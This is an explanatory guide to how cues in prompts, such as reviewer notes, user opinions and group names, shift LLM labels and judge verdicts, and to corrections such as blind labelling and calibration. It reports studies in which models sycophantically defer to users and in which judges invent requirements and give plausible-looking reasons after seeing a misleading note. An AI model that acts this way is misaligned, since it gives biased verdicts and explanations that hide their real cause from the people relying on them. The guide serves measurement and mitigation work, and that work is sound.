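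The researchers examined two of the models in detail, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They used the logit lens, which converts the internal state after each layer into scores for the possible answers, as if that layer were the last. Up to about layer 16, the scores were similar with and without the opinion. The correct answer then scored highest when the prompt had no opinion. When the opinion was included, the user's answer became the highest-scoring at around layer 19, and the correct answer never had a large lead.

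Wang and colleagues describe this as the opinion overriding what the model has learned. But judging by the scores, the opinion seems to have kept a preference for the correct answer from forming. Neither description fits the simple picture in which the opinion adds a constant to evidence the model has already weighed. The process also seems to differ from that of a judge that writes down the correct finding and then defers to a note.

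To test whether these internal differences cause the answers, the researchers copied the internal state from one run into another. Copying it from a run without the opinion made Llama agree with the user less often, and copying it the other way made Llama agree more often. But they did this at layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen2.5 7B, at or near the end of each model, where the state largely determines the answer. The result therefore doesn't confirm where the opinion first took effect.

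Claims of expertise changed each model's agreement rate by at most 4.4 points. Llama's internal states were nearly the same whether users called themselves beginners, intermediates or experts. First-person opinions sway models more than third-person ones, and they also changed the internal state more.

These findings may not carry over to other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave more weight to a note from an expert than to one from an earlier language-model judge. Even small open models differ from one another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the representations of agreement on factual questions and agreement on matters of opinion were more unified in Gemma 3 12B than in Llama 3.1 8B.

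*Not One Belief* (2026) separated the user's stance, such as "I think you are wrong", from the answer the user proposed. For short factual questions, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect on the model's answers. A note that names a label may therefore be riskier than one that only expresses disapproval, though nobody has shown this for labelling tasks.

### Expectations and images

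A similar conflict arises in models that read images when a picture contradicts what they learned from text. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture in which a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most models answered 114, the correct total.

Their test contains 4,500 pictures of unusual but possible scenes, each with a multiple-choice question. A model answers first without the picture, which reveals the answer it expects, and then with it. The researchers left out questions that the model had answered correctly without the picture. On the rest, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept their expected answer 26% to 30% of the time, and the 21 open models did so 30% to 72% of the time.

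Ma and colleagues also measured how much the picture added to the log-odds of the correct answer in the open models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it added 10.6 on average, enough to raise a probability of 0.001 to 0.98, yet the model kept its expected answer on 42.7% of the questions. The average combines pictures that changed the answer decisively with others that had little effect, so a single constant is misleading here too.

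These percentages don't measure the effect of expectations alone, because a model may also give the expected answer when it can't make out the picture. Xie and Alanwar isolated the effect of expectations by changing one word in the question. They recolored objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and asked for the color of either "the banana" or "the object". Naming an object with a typical color made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the color in the picture. Naming an object without a typical color had no effect or made them slightly more likely to report it.

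The researchers then removed the color from the photographs in steps. In five of the six models, the name's relative effect grew from 6–12% in the clear photographs to 10–36% in faded ones. As with borderline texts, context had more influence when the item provided weaker evidence.

### Model size and capability

Neither a model's size nor its general capability has reliably predicted how easily context sways it. Kapetanovic and colleagues found no steady trend with size across the three Llama models they tested. Brown and colleagues report that capability didn't predict how easily a false note swayed their four judges, and that the proprietary and open models were about equally susceptible. In Temkit's experiment, the effect was about half as large for GPT-5.2 as for the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano, but the differences between small and large Claude models were too small to be reliable.

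Some older work found that larger models were worse. In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) gave models labelled examples of emotions in social media posts. The models' labels were reliably closer to those they gave when the example labels were random than to the correct labels, and this was more pronounced in larger models. For images, Ma and colleagues' average results improve with model size. InternVL3.5 kept its expected answer 51.5% of the time with 2 billion parameters and 30.0% with 38 billion. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that size doesn't help, which fits certain kinds of question better than the overall results.

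Newer models aren't reliably steadier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) put language-model judges through twelve bias tests and counted how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would produce. Per 100 verdicts, there were 14.0 such changes for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median judge from 2026.

### Risk table

The table can help a tester decide which items and prompts to check first. Its least certain entry is ease of verification. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges are harder to mislead when they can run a decisive check, such as a software test, but they didn't measure this. Databases are also easy to check, yet notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts on the database dataset than on any of their others.

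| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item ambiguity | Repeated blind runs give the same label | Repeated blind runs give different labels | Temkit for yes-or-no judgments, *It's Not Always Sycophancy* for multiple-choice answers |
| Ease of verification | A decisive check is available | The judge has to interpret incomplete evidence | One study (Brown and colleagues), as an untested suggestion with mixed support |
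| Assertion | The cue asks the judge to check something | The cue states the answer as a fact | Brown and colleagues for judging, Hu and Qu for answering questions |
| Certainty of the wording | "Possibly" | "Definitely" | One study of judging (Brown and colleagues, one judge). Du and colleagues found hedged claims less persuasive on factual questions but no significant effect of "definitely" |
| Position of a note | In the middle of an agent's record | In the system prompt or a final user message | One study (Brown and colleagues, one judge) |
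| Position of earlier answers | No known safer position | No known riskier position | One study (Temkit), which found the same shift wherever five one-sided answers appeared among 50 |

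## Choosing controls and what each one achieves

The most reliable control is to leave the cue out of the prompt, because a verdict can't affect the model's label if the model never receives it, however persuasive the verdict or unclear the item. The other controls are for context that has to stay, and each corrects only some of its effects.

### Withholding the cue

The program that assembles the prompt should include only the fields that the codebook allows. This is safer than excluding a list of forbidden fields, which would miss any tag added to the system later. If the item contains names that the label should not depend on, the program can replace each with a neutral one, such as "Party A", and use the same replacement throughout the item. It should also make a fresh call for each item, so that earlier labels and neighbouring items don't become context.

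The prompt should also leave out the study's hypothesis. A harmless-looking sentence about the project can include it by accident. For example, "These speeches are for a study of rising hostility to immigrants" reveals to the model what the researcher expects to find.

Removing information later in the same conversation is not enough. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 65 descriptions of yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's gender and race, and compared each answer with the answer to a blind version that mentioned neither and used "they". On average, the log-odds of "yes" differed from the blind version by 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. (Some of this may come from the change of pronouns.)

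In another condition, the model saw the full description and then a redacted one, and was asked to answer as if it had seen only the redacted one. Differences between groups were no longer significant, but the average distance from the blind answers rose to 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, so getting a blind answer requires sending the redacted text in a fresh call.

Redaction also needs checking. Christian and Mazor told models to ignore race and gender, then let them write prompts for a fresh copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 never stated either attribute outright, but 33% of its prompts still contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. A tester can look for such leaks by asking a separate model to guess the missing attribute from the redacted items. If it guesses better than chance, the text still reveals the attribute. Some leaks are unavoidable. For example, the policies in a speech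 may reveal the speaker's party, but removing them would destroy the item.

Withholding a cue from the prompt removes only that cue's effect on the labels. A judge that is too lenient with every item will still be too lenient, and labels that the cue would have corrected will stay wrong.

### Recording a blind label before disclosing the context

If the final decision needs outside evidence, the judge can still label the item before seeing that evidence. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed a procedure like this for forensic DNA analysis, in which the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and documents the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Otherwise, the analyst might use the profile to interpret an unclear sample and then count the resulting match as evidence against the suspect. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis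 on working in a fixed order after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, partly because an official review had pointed to this kind of circular reasoning.

Later versions added rules for what happens after disclosure. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes linear sequential unmasking, which limits how far examiners may change their first analysis after seeing the suspect's material and requires them to document any change. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains an expanded version that covers all the information an expert needs. The expert starts with the evidence itself, such as the disputed document in a handwriting case, and then receives the rest, with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first.

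The original proposal was based more on reasoning than on measured results. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2009), in *Authors' Response*, agreed that the field needed research on how much such effects influence DNA interpretation, but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that they have no influence.

For a language model, the procedure could look like this:

1. Give the model the item, the definitions and any context it needs to understand the item. Save the label.
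2. Make a fresh call that adds the least suggestive piece of outside evidence, such as the author's record. Save this label too.
3. Add the remaining pieces one at a time, in fresh calls, and leave explicit verdicts until last.
4. Use a rule written in advance to decide which label counts for which purpose, and send important disagreements to a person.

The saved labels show at which step the label changed, though a single change may be noise. Fresh calls matter because asking a model to reconsider in the same conversation can change its answer even without new information, as happened when Hu and Qu asked for a double-check.

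The model should not apply the rule in step 4 itself. In a second experiment, Christian and Mazor described disputes between the user and another person, and gave each model the verdict of a copy of the same model that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed this blind verdict in 83% of cases when it favoured the user and in 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But the same gap would appear if the model weighed the blind verdict against its existing preference for the user's side, so the gap alone doesn't show that the sycophancy was intentional. Under either explanation, the final label depends partly on which side is the user's.

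Sequential disclosure preserves a label made without the context and records any change the context causes. It doesn't make the label given with the context more accurate, and it at least doubles the number of calls.

### Averaging over opposed framings

Some context can't be removed. When a judge compares two answers, one has to come first. The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the results. Christian and Mazor did this in their dispute experiment, presenting each of 60 disputes in four ways, with either party as the user and either account first.

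Averaging removes the bias if the two framings have equal and opposite effects. If one adds 1 to an item's log-odds and the other subtracts 1, the average is the blind value. If the effects are unequal, part of the bias remains. Suppose an answer has blind log-odds of 0.5 for "pass", a note claiming success adds 1 and a note claiming failure subtracts 3. The two results are 1.5 and −2.5, and their average is −0.5, so the label changes from "pass" to "fail". Unequal effects are a realistic problem because, on four of Brown and colleagues' five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did.

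Averaging also fails if the judge copies the cue. The two framings then produce one "pass" and one "fail" for every item, so the average contains no information about the work. These items are easy to find because their labels change with the framing, and a person can review them.

An average over the whole dataset is an even weaker safeguard. GPT-4.1 favoured the user in most disputes but leaned against the user in a minority. As Christian and Mazor point out, a bias towards one user doesn't make up for a bias against another.

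### Asking about each label separately

The order of the options can affect which label a model picks. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, measured this with tests borrowed from survey research. Three Llama 3.1 models read 816 abstracts of biomedical papers and classified each paper's main contribution as an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Reordering the options, moving them around or asking which contributions were *not* the main one changed between 10.5% and 25.4% of the labels from the smallest model (8 billion parameters). For the largest (405 billion), these changes still affected more than 5% of labels on average. Asking which contributions were *not* the main one also makes the question harder, so not every change it caused was an effect of order.

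Li's alternative is to ask a yes-or-no question about each label in its own call, such as whether the paper's main contribution is a technical advance. The probabilities of "yes" are then divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. Li uses the result to score how far the model is from guessing:

R = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1/k))

Here k is the number of labels and pᵢ is the probability of label i. With three labels, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an R of 0.70. For a paper on setting health care priorities in Oregon, the smallest model gave the labels probabilities of 0.326, 0.337 and 0.337, so R was 0.00, even though the model would still have returned a label if asked to choose one from a list.

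Asking about each label in a separate call removes label-order effects, because no call contains a list. It doesn't remove the effect of a reviewer's note, which would still be in every call, and it may introduce a general tendency to answer "yes". Dividing each probability by their sum hides this tendency. Three probabilities of 0.90 and three of 0.05 both become one third each, although the model accepted every label in the first case and rejected every label in the second. The tester should therefore keep the original probabilities. Separate questions work better for labels that can be judged independently, such as whether a post contains a threat and whether it contains an insult, than for deciding on a paper's *main* contribution, which requires comparing the possibilities.

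### Calibrating against an empty item

A content-free input helps estimate and correct a prompt's bias towards particular labels. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) replaced the item with an input such as "N/A", recorded the probability of each label, and used those probabilities to adjust the model's other answers. In a prompt for labelling film reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when it should ideally have been 50%.

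The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input:

calibrated score = P(label | item, context) / P(label | content-free input, context)

Suppose a review gets probabilities of 0.60 for "positive" and 0.40 for "negative". Dividing these by 0.618 and 0.382 gives scores of 0.97 and 1.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the scores become 0.48 and 0.52, so the label changes to "negative".

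With two labels, this calibration is the same as subtracting a constant from the log-odds of every item. It suits biases that act as a constant, as the three that Zhao and colleagues addressed roughly do. GPT-3 was biased towards labels that appeared often among the examples in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and labels that are common words. On a dataset with equal numbers of each topic, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on GPT-2 and GPT-3, both long outdated.

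*LAMPO* (2024) points out that this method needs label probabilities, which many commercial models don't return. If a judge writes out its reasoning before the label, it may also give one label almost all of the probability, which leaves the method little to correct.

"N/A" is not always neutral either. *LAMPO* notes that an empty text is "non-hateful", so forcing its label probabilities to be equal biases the judge toward "hateful". *Batch Calibration* (2023) notes that in tasks with two texts, a model may label an "N/A" answer as matching an "N/A" question. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the dataset and averages over several samples, but *Batch Calibration* found that this also failed on a test that pairs questions with answers.

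For a cue such as a notice about stakes, a tester could calibrate with "N/A" twice, with and without the notice, and subtract only the difference between the two results. This would preserve the judge's legitimate expectation about an empty text. The tester would have to check that the notice shifted the results for real items as much as for "N/A", since the method would work only in that case. It is poorly suited to a reviewer's note, because judges follow such notes completely on some items and ignore them on others.

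### Instructions to ignore the cue

Telling the model to disregard the cue takes one line, so it is often the first thing people try. In Christian and Mazor's experiment on race and gender, it moved the answers further from the blind ones:

| Instruction | Distance from blind answer, Qwen2.5 7B | Distance from blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
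| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, but they also changed how readily the models said "yes" to anyone. The blind version used for comparison contained no such instruction, so some of the added distance from it may come from the instruction itself rather than from a failure to ignore race and gender. An instruction can also overcorrect. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 favoured the user by an average of 9.34 in log-odds, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.94.

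Brown and colleagues had more success with judges that could use tools. They tested four countermeasures on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the expert's note always contradicting its blind verdict:

| Countermeasure | Harmful flips, before and after | Helpful flips, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable or adversarial | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| Checklist that requires observed evidence for each criterion | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
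| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| Second pass that overturns a "fail" verdict if it cites no specific failure | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

The starting rates differ from Sonnet's 11% and 33% in the main experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Brown and colleagues also call the reductions an optimistic bound, because they wrote the warning and the guidance knowing what kind of cue the judge would face.

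The checklist probably did little because Sonnet usually had the right evidence but still followed the note. The second pass can only overturn a "fail", so it can't correct a judge that accepts bad work.

Under the same assumptions as the earlier break-even calculation, the warning makes Sonnet more accurate than the note alone only if reviewers are right less than about 68% of the time. Notes from reviewers who are right 80% of the time raise its accuracy by about 3.4 points without the warning and 1.7 points with it. If the purpose is to check the reviewers, though, withholding the note is better than adding the warning, because the note overturns 5% of correct verdicts even with the warning.

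Brown and colleagues argue against simply hiding earlier verdicts, because a note sometimes prompts a useful check. They would prefer a judge that accepts a note only when its own investigation confirms it, but none of their four countermeasures produced one. Rewriting the note to say what to check, without giving the verdict, might keep some of the benefit of prompting a check, since notes of that kind influenced Sonnet much less than assertions did.

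### Why a warning can work on one task and fail on another

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two instructions with GPT-4.1. One was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notices. The other told the judge to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. On one summary, the average scores were:

| Instruction | Without the added block | With the added block | Difference |
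|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the effect of the block, and step-by-step analysis made it larger. The table shows that the warning raised the blind score by about as much as the score with the block, so the judge gave higher scores overall but was no less sensitive to the block. A tester who looked only at the scores with the block could easily conclude that the warning had worked, because it raised their average from 3.817 to 4.043, closer to the original blind score of 4.245.

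The same instructions gave a different result on the compliance messages. These are the numbers of correct labels among all 441 messages, calculated from the study's percentages for the two groups of messages:

| Instruction | Without an earlier label | With a wrong earlier label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 215 | 175 | −40 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 231 | 187 | −44 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | −16 |

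Most of the warning's benefit came from the 219 messages that the old classifier had labelled correctly. With the warning, a wrong earlier label caused no net change in GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages. Seven of the 163 correct labels (4.3%) still changed to the wrong label given in the prompt, compared with 10.2% without the warning, but corrections to other labels offset these seven changes.

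The scoring test suggests how both findings can be true. With the warning, GPT-4.1's new score no longer rose with the earlier one, but it was still lower whenever the block was present. A warning that stops a judge from following a cue would prevent many wrong labels, because cues reduce accuracy mainly by suggesting a particular label. It would not stop the judge from becoming stricter overall, which was most of the effect on the summary. Brown and colleagues' note also contained a verdict, and the warning helped there too. Nobody has tested this explanation, the scoring result comes from a single text, and the experiments also differed in their models, tasks and wording.

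A team therefore can't assume that a control will have the same effect it had in someone else's study. It should test the control on its own model and items, collecting blind and informed labels both with and without the control. The control works if it shrinks the gap between blind and informed labels. Comparing the two sets of blind labels with trusted labels shows whether the control has damaged or improved the labels in other ways. In the compliance data, the warning corrected 18 more of the old classifier's errors even when the prompt contained no earlier label to disregard.

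### Why the model's explanation is not enough

Some explanations reveal the problem, as when the judge in the database example wrote that it was deferring to the expert. Others look like ordinary strict grading. One of Brown and colleagues' agents had to write three distinct, non-empty macros for a text editor. Without a note, the judge rated the work 100% complete. With a note claiming failure, it confirmed that the output matched the expected file exactly but rated the work 88% complete, saying that two of the macros were not "meaningful", which the task had never required.

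In another case, an agent named a Wikipedia page in a footnote without pasting the link. When there was no note, the judge passed the work in all three runs, reasoning that the footnote implied the link. When a note claimed the work had failed, the judge failed it in all three runs, partly because the link was missing. Both readings are defensible. Someone who saw only the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the note had influenced it, because the facts are accurate and the final reasoning never mentions an expert.

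Searching the model's explanations for mentions of the cue doesn't solve this either, as the experiments with authors' ages and education showed. Explanations are worth reading because they can reveal an invented requirement or a factual mistake, but they can't replace a run without the cue.

### One prompt before and after

Suppose a team wants to know how often its reviewers miss offers of illegal drugs in a group chat. Its software currently produces this prompt:

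> We think our reviewers miss a lot of drug offers. Label each of the 20 posts below "offer" or "no offer".
>
> Post 1, by Kyle M. (two earlier violations)
> First-pass label: no offer
> Reviewer's note: "Snow" means cocaine in this chat. I checked this one and it's only a joke.
> Text: "Got snow for the weekend, message me."

After the changes, the first call for this post contains only:

> Label the post "offer" or "no offer". An offer is a message in which the writer proposes to sell or give someone an illegal drug. Talking about drug use is not an offer.
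>
> Background: In this chat, "snow" means cocaine.
> Text: "Got snow for the weekend, message me."

The new prompt leaves out the team's suspicion, the other 19 posts, the author's name and record, the first-pass label and the reviewer's verdict. It keeps the explanation of the slang, which the program now gives with every post from this chat. The added definition would have been needed even without any cues.

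The software saves this blind label and uses it to check the reviewers. If the team also needs a decision about the post itself, a second call can add the author's record and a third can add the reviewer's note. The software saves each label separately. If the blind label is "offer" and the label with the note is "no offer", a person reads the post. The first call still lists "offer" before "no offer", so the team should also run a sample with the order reversed to see whether the labels change.

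## Working out what shifted labels do to a study's conclusions

Sometimes a cue has to stay in the prompt, or a researcher notices it only after the model has labelled 50,000 speeches. The harm then depends on what the study reports. If the cue raises every group's share of a label by the same amount, it invalidates claims about how common something is but may barely affect comparisons between groups. If it appears only with one group's items, it can make the groups look different when they aren't.

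### From the true rate to the measured rate

Two numbers describe a model's errors on a yes-or-no label. Sensitivity is the share of harmful posts that the model labels harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless posts that it labels harmless. The model's "harmful" pile contains the harmful posts it catches and the harmless posts it gets wrong, so:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

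Suppose a platform compares two groups of 1,000 posts, each with 200 harmful posts. The prompts for the first group contain no cue, and the model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. For the second group, the software adds a line to each prompt stating that a user reported the post. This raises sensitivity to 0.95 and lowers specificity to 0.85.

| | First group | Second group, with the cue |
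|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts labelled harmful | 180 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Harmless posts labelled harmful | 40 of 800 | 120 of 800 |
| Measured rate | 22% | 31% |
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Correct labels | 94% | 87% |

The platform would report a 9-point gap between two groups that are equally harmful. The gap is about 4.6 times its standard error, so it would easily pass a significance test. Labelling more posts would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

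Harmless posts account for 80 of the 90 extra "harmful" labels. They outnumber harmful posts four to one, so a one-point change in specificity moves the measured rate four times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity. If the true rate were 2%, the effect would be 49 times as large. For a rare label, a cue that slightly raises the false positive rate can therefore distort the measured rate more than one that makes the model miss many real cases.

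False gaps can be larger than 9 points. In the experiment with Austrian election manifestos, for example, the party names could create a gap of almost 30 points between the Greens and the Freedom Party even if their statements were identical.

### The same cue in every prompt

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both groups, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives:

measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

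The part in brackets is Youden's J, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the truth. If the true difference is zero, so is the measured one, however bad the labels are. A real difference shrinks. Suppose that the true rates are 20% and 30%:

| Labels | First group | Second group | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue (J = 0.85) | 22% | 30.5% | 8.5 points |
| Cue in both groups (J = 0.80) | 31% | 39% | 8 points |

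The model's ordinary errors reduce the 10-point gap to 8.5 points, and the cue reduces it by only another half point. Ratios change more. For example, harmful posts are actually 1.5 times as common in the second group, but with the cue they appear only 1.26 times as common.

A cue does more damage when the model sometimes copies it. If the model labels a random 30% of posts harmful because the cue suggests it, and judges the rest as it would without the cue, J falls from 0.85 to 0.595 and the measured gap falls to about 6 points.

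Putting the same cue in every prompt doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups, though. If the cue mostly flips the labels of borderline posts and one group has more of them, specificity will fall further in that group, which can create a false gap between the groups.

### Errors that differ between groups without a cue

Errors can also depend on the group when the prompt doesn't mention the group. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts described their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews by marking each answer for themes such as religious aspirations or low educational ambitions. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two versions of Llama 2 then coded answers for 19 of these themes,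 one question and answer at a time.

ChatGPT's codes matched the sociologists' 90.9% of the time. But ChatGPT marked secular aspirations about three times as often as religious ones, while the sociologists marked them only 1.2 times as often. For many themes, the models' errors were also related to the parents' characteristics, such as refugee status, education and sex.

These errors changed the findings. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts did, and the sex of the eldest child made no significant difference. In ChatGPT's codes, refugees and hosts did not differ significantly, but low ambitions were significantly more common for sons.

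Ashwin and colleagues also trained small, conventional classifiers on the sociologists' codes. These classifiers' errors were related to the parents' characteristics for only one of the 19 themes, about what chance would produce at a 5% threshold. The language models are long outdated, and they worked from machine translations. But the result shows that removing every cue doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Refugees and hosts talk about different lives, so a model may classify one group's answers more accurately.

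### Correcting with known error rates

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges. It brings both groups of posts back to 20%:

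first group: (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.17 / 0.85 = 0.20

second group: (0.31 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20

This correction works because it uses each group's own error rates. Trusted labels are expensive, so the platform might measure the judge's error rates only in the first group and use them for both. The second group's corrected rate would then be 0.26/0.85, or 30.6%, and the false gap would grow from 9 points to 10.6.

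Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Judges marked the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
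| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge's J was 0.382 for Qwen's answers but only 0.094 for Gemma's. Because the correction divides by J, Gemma's value multiplies any error in the numerator more than tenfold. Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

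In mathematics, the judge's J was higher for both models, and the difference in J between them could have been due to chance. Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but using shared error rates still put it 8.9 points behind, a significant difference. A test that finds no difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each group with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between groups.

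With too few trusted labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether items that language models recommended were really in a catalogue. On one film dataset, it had only three trusted labels from which to estimate the judge's specificity, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

### Correcting with a random sample of trusted labels

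Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, a researcher can measure directly how far the model's errors move the rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this by subtracting the average error in a random sample:

corrected rate = model's rate over all items − average of (model's label − trusted label) in the sample

Each label counts as 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "not harmful". Suppose the model labels 10,000 posts from the second group, with the cue in the prompt, and labels 31% of them harmful. Experts and the model, using the same prompt, then each label another 200 posts drawn at random from the same source. The model labels 24 harmless posts harmful and 2 harmful posts harmless. Its average error is (24 − 2)/200, or 11 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 31% − 11 points, or 20%.

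The method also gives a confidence interval:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / trusted items + variance of the model's labels / other items)

Here the margin is 4.8 points, compared with 5.5 points if the researcher ignored the model and used only the 200 trusted labels. Without the cue, the model would make 12 errors in such a sample instead of 26, and the margin would be 3.5 points. Getting a margin that small with the contaminated labels would take about 400 trusted labels. So even when a correction removes the bias from the cue, the researcher has to accept a wider margin or pay for more trusted labels.

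*PPI++* (2023) reduces this cost by adjusting how much the model's labels count:

corrected rate = trusted rate in the sample + weight × (model's rate over all items − model's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses the trusted labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the margin from 4.8 points to about 4.0. When Fiedler applied this method to the biology answers, with separate trusted labels for each model, it correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated a lead of 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and the interval didn't include the true value.

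Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for studies that go on to analyse the labels in a regression. It gives every item a corrected value:

corrected value = predicted label + (trusted label − predicted label) / sampling probability

The second part applies only to items in the trusted sample. The predicted label can be the model's own label, though Egami and colleagues normally train a second model to predict the trusted label from the model's label and other information. Suppose experts label a random 200 of 10,000 posts, so each post has a sampling probability of 0.02. If the model labeled one of these posts harmful (1) and the experts labeled it not harmful (0), its corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.02, or −49. This value isn't meaningful for a single post, but each sampled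 post represents 50 posts, and the average over all the posts comes out right. The researcher can then use the corrected values instead of the labels in a regression.

Simply replacing the model's labels with the experts' labels in the sample would fix only 2% of the posts and lower the measured rate from 31% to about 30.8%.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40% of the time, even though 90% of the labels were correct. They also tested real labels from Flan-UL2, an older open model. On a misinformation dataset, 77.6% of its labels were correct, but the measured rates were off by an average of 9.0 points. With 100 trusted labels, the correction removed this bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the trusted labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where only 56.6% of the model's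 labels were correct, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with the trusted labels alone, so the model's labels barely improved the estimate.

### What the trusted sample has to contain

The experts must not see the cue or the model's verdict. If they see the cue and repeat half of the model's mistakes, the measured error falls from 11 points to 5.5, and the corrected rate is 25.5% instead of 20%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this could have pulled people's labels towards it. The model, however, must label the sample with the cue in the prompt, because the correction has to measure the errors the model made in the rest of the data.

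The sample must also cover every group in the comparison. If the experts label only posts from the first group, where the model's errors add 2 points, subtracting 2 points from both groups gives 20% and 29%, so the false gap is still 9 points. Pooling a sample from both groups and subtracting the average error of 6.5 points gives 15.5% and 24.5%, which leaves the same gap. Each group needs its own correction. A regression with the corrected values of Egami and colleagues does this automatically if every item had a known chance above zero of entering the sample. The chances can differ, so a researcher can sample more heavily from a small group or from borderline items.

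These methods can correct a percentage or a comparison, but they don't show which of the remaining labels are wrong, so they can't correct a moderator's decision about a particular post.

### How often model labels change a finding

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often researchers would reach a different conclusion with a model's labels than with human ones. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the model's labels and the human labels gave the same result at the usual 5% significance threshold.

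| Labels | False difference | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first column is a share of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two are shares of the hypotheses where human labels did show one. The overall risk is half the sum of all three columns, which weights the two kinds of hypothesis equally.

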